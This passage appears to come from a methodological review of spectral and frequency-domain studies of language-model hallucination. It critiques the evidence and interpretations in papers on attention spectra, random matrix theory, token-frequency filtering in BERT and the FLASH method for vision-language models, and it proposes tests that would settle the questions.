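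The same happens with connectivity. Semantic errors raise it in the GPT-2 models and lower it in the newer ones. Noël explains the rise as the model imposing too much coherence on false content. By that reasoning, the fall in Qwen2.5-7B would mean too little coherence, and Noël attributes the difference to the model. Because this account allows either direction, we can't use it to predict whether semantic errors will raise or lower connectivity in another model.

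### Order and disorder

In the later paper on tool calls, Noël describes hallucination as a "thermodynamic state change" in which attention turns into noise. In physics, a change of state is abrupt. Water near its freezing point becomes ice after a tiny drop in temperature. The comparison therefore leads to two predictions that don't follow from a classifier's score. Measurements from good and bad tool calls should form two clusters with little in between. If researchers make a request gradually harder, the spectrum should jump at about the point where the model starts to fail.

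Noël's main evidence is the smoothness of layer 26 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has an AUROC of 0.541. Two normal curves of equal width would give the same AUROC if their centres were only about 0.15 standard deviations apart, so they would overlap almost completely instead of forming two clusters. Other features in the same study separate the groups better, but a moderate difference between averages isn't a change of state either. The parameter Noël varied gradually was the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, and detection got worse as it rose.

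In Khazem's paper, by contrast, correct answers to questions resemble random matrices, while hallucinated answers show the independent spacing that physicists associate with more regular, "integrable" systems. The other paper links errors in question answering with noise. The two papers measure different things, so both sets of numbers could be right, but they don't support a common theory that hallucination is disorder.

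Khazem writes in the introduction that random matrix theory predicts the spectrum of healthy reasoning. But after the pattern reverses on two mathematics benchmarks, Khazem writes in the discussion that the theory doesn't predict whether a given pattern will accompany correct or incorrect reasoning on a task. Khazem suggests that correct mathematics has more structured attention because it proceeds step by step. This explanation is plausible, but Khazem proposed it after seeing the result. Testing it would mean choosing new tasks, ranking them in advance by how local their reasoning is, and predicting the direction of the pattern for each.

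Khazem proposes a mechanism: when attention splits into weakly linked groups of tokens, information can't travel far enough to correct mistakes. But a correct answer made of two unrelated parts could show the same split. Eigenvalues repel each other only within a connected group, so combining the spectra of two unconnected random groups lowers the average spacing ratio from about 0.54 to about 0.42. To test whether the split causes errors, one could strengthen the links between groups and check whether this corrects more wrong answers than equally large changes within the groups.

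### Filtering along the tokens

Tamkin and colleagues' work on BERT comes much closer to passing the three tests. A frequency along the tokens corresponds to a length of text, so they could predict which band each probe would need, and the results from the filtered states matched the prediction. They didn't shuffle the tokens, but doing so would preserve the average over the document, and most of the topic information with it, while the bands for clauses and sentences would lose their meaning.

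Filtering BERT's states after it has computed them changes only what a probe can read from them, so the evidence about behaviour comes from a version of BERT trained with the filters built in. In the test, 100 consecutive tokens were hidden in the middle of a passage, so the model had to rely on distant text to fill the gap. The filtered model gave the missing words higher probabilities than an ordinary BERT with the same extra training did. Its predictions also got worse for words just outside the gap, which didn't happen with the ordinary BERT. Both effects fit a model that relies more on distant text, which the slow bands should encourage.

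The nearest equivalent for hallucination concerns models that describe images. In *Beyond Attention Imbalance*, Lu, Suo and colleagues (2026) put a model's image tokens back into their square grid and apply a cosine transform horizontally and vertically, so a frequency corresponds to the size of a visual detail. Their method, FLASH, aims to strengthen fine detail in the vectors that attention passes on, to address errors where the model attends to the right place but misidentifies what is there. It also weakens fine detail in the attention scores, to address errors where the model attends too strongly to an irrelevant patch. Both changes keep the overall size of the signal constant, so neither simply makes it stronger.

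With LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of image descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 30.5% to 25.0% on the AMBER benchmark, but only from 48.1% to 47.5% on CHAIR, another test of image descriptions. These results come from intervening on frequency, and the effect on AMBER is in the predicted direction.

The results don't support the explanation in terms of two error types. Changing only the vectors lowered the AMBER rate by 5.0 points, and changing only the attention scores lowered it by 5.25. If the two changes corrected separate errors, using both should lower the rate by about 10 points, but it fell by 5.5. The two changes seem to correct largely the same answers. Lu and colleagues could settle this by first sorting the errors into types, then measuring which types each change corrects.

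It's also unclear whether the change to the vectors strengthens fine detail at all. The published formula replaces each coefficient $C$ with

$$\operatorname{sgn}(C)\,|C|^{M}, \qquad M \ge 1$$

where $M$ is larger for finer detail. With $M = 1.5$, a coefficient of 4 becomes 8, but a coefficient of 0.25 becomes 0.125. Whether the fine detail grows or shrinks therefore depends on whether its coefficients are above or below 1. The main results compare FLASH with other ways of reducing hallucination, whereas testing the role of frequency would take an equally large change that ignores it.

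"High frequency" also means different things in these studies. Noël associates errors with too much high-frequency energy in the hidden states, while Lu and colleagues find too little of it in the text queries of hallucinated answers. Frequency describes differences between tokens linked by attention in the first study and detail on an image grid in the second, so the results don't contradict each other, but they don't establish a general rule about errors either.

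### A comparable result for hallucination in text

A convincing study of text would begin with a frequency that follows from the error itself. Suppose a model's hidden state moves by an amount $a$ in some direction during an unsupported passage of $L$ tokens and then moves back. The magnitude of the transform at $f$ cycles per token is

$$|X(f)| = a\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f L)}{\sin(\pi f)}\right|$$

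For a passage of $L$ tokens, about 90% of the energy lies at frequencies below $1/L$ cycles per token, which is 0.05 for 20 tokens and 0.025 for 40. The useful band should therefore move down as the unsupported passages get longer. Researchers could check this on texts where annotators have marked the unsupported words, by removing one band at a time and measuring how much detection worsens. Shuffling the tokens should also spread the energy across frequencies and remove the advantage of the low-frequency band.

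These results alone would show only that frequency describes how long the unsupported passage is, which a probe that scored each token could measure directly. Slow variation could also help cause such passages, because attention can combine the states of many tokens at once, making a pattern across tokens, unlike one across layers, available to the rest of the model. To test this, the researchers would weaken the slow band along that one direction while the model writes, using only tokens it has already produced, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in another band or a random direction. If slow variation helps to sustain unsupported passages, weakening it should make them rarer or shorter while leaving single wrong dates and the model's grammar mostly unchanged. General damage to the model would probably not be so selective.
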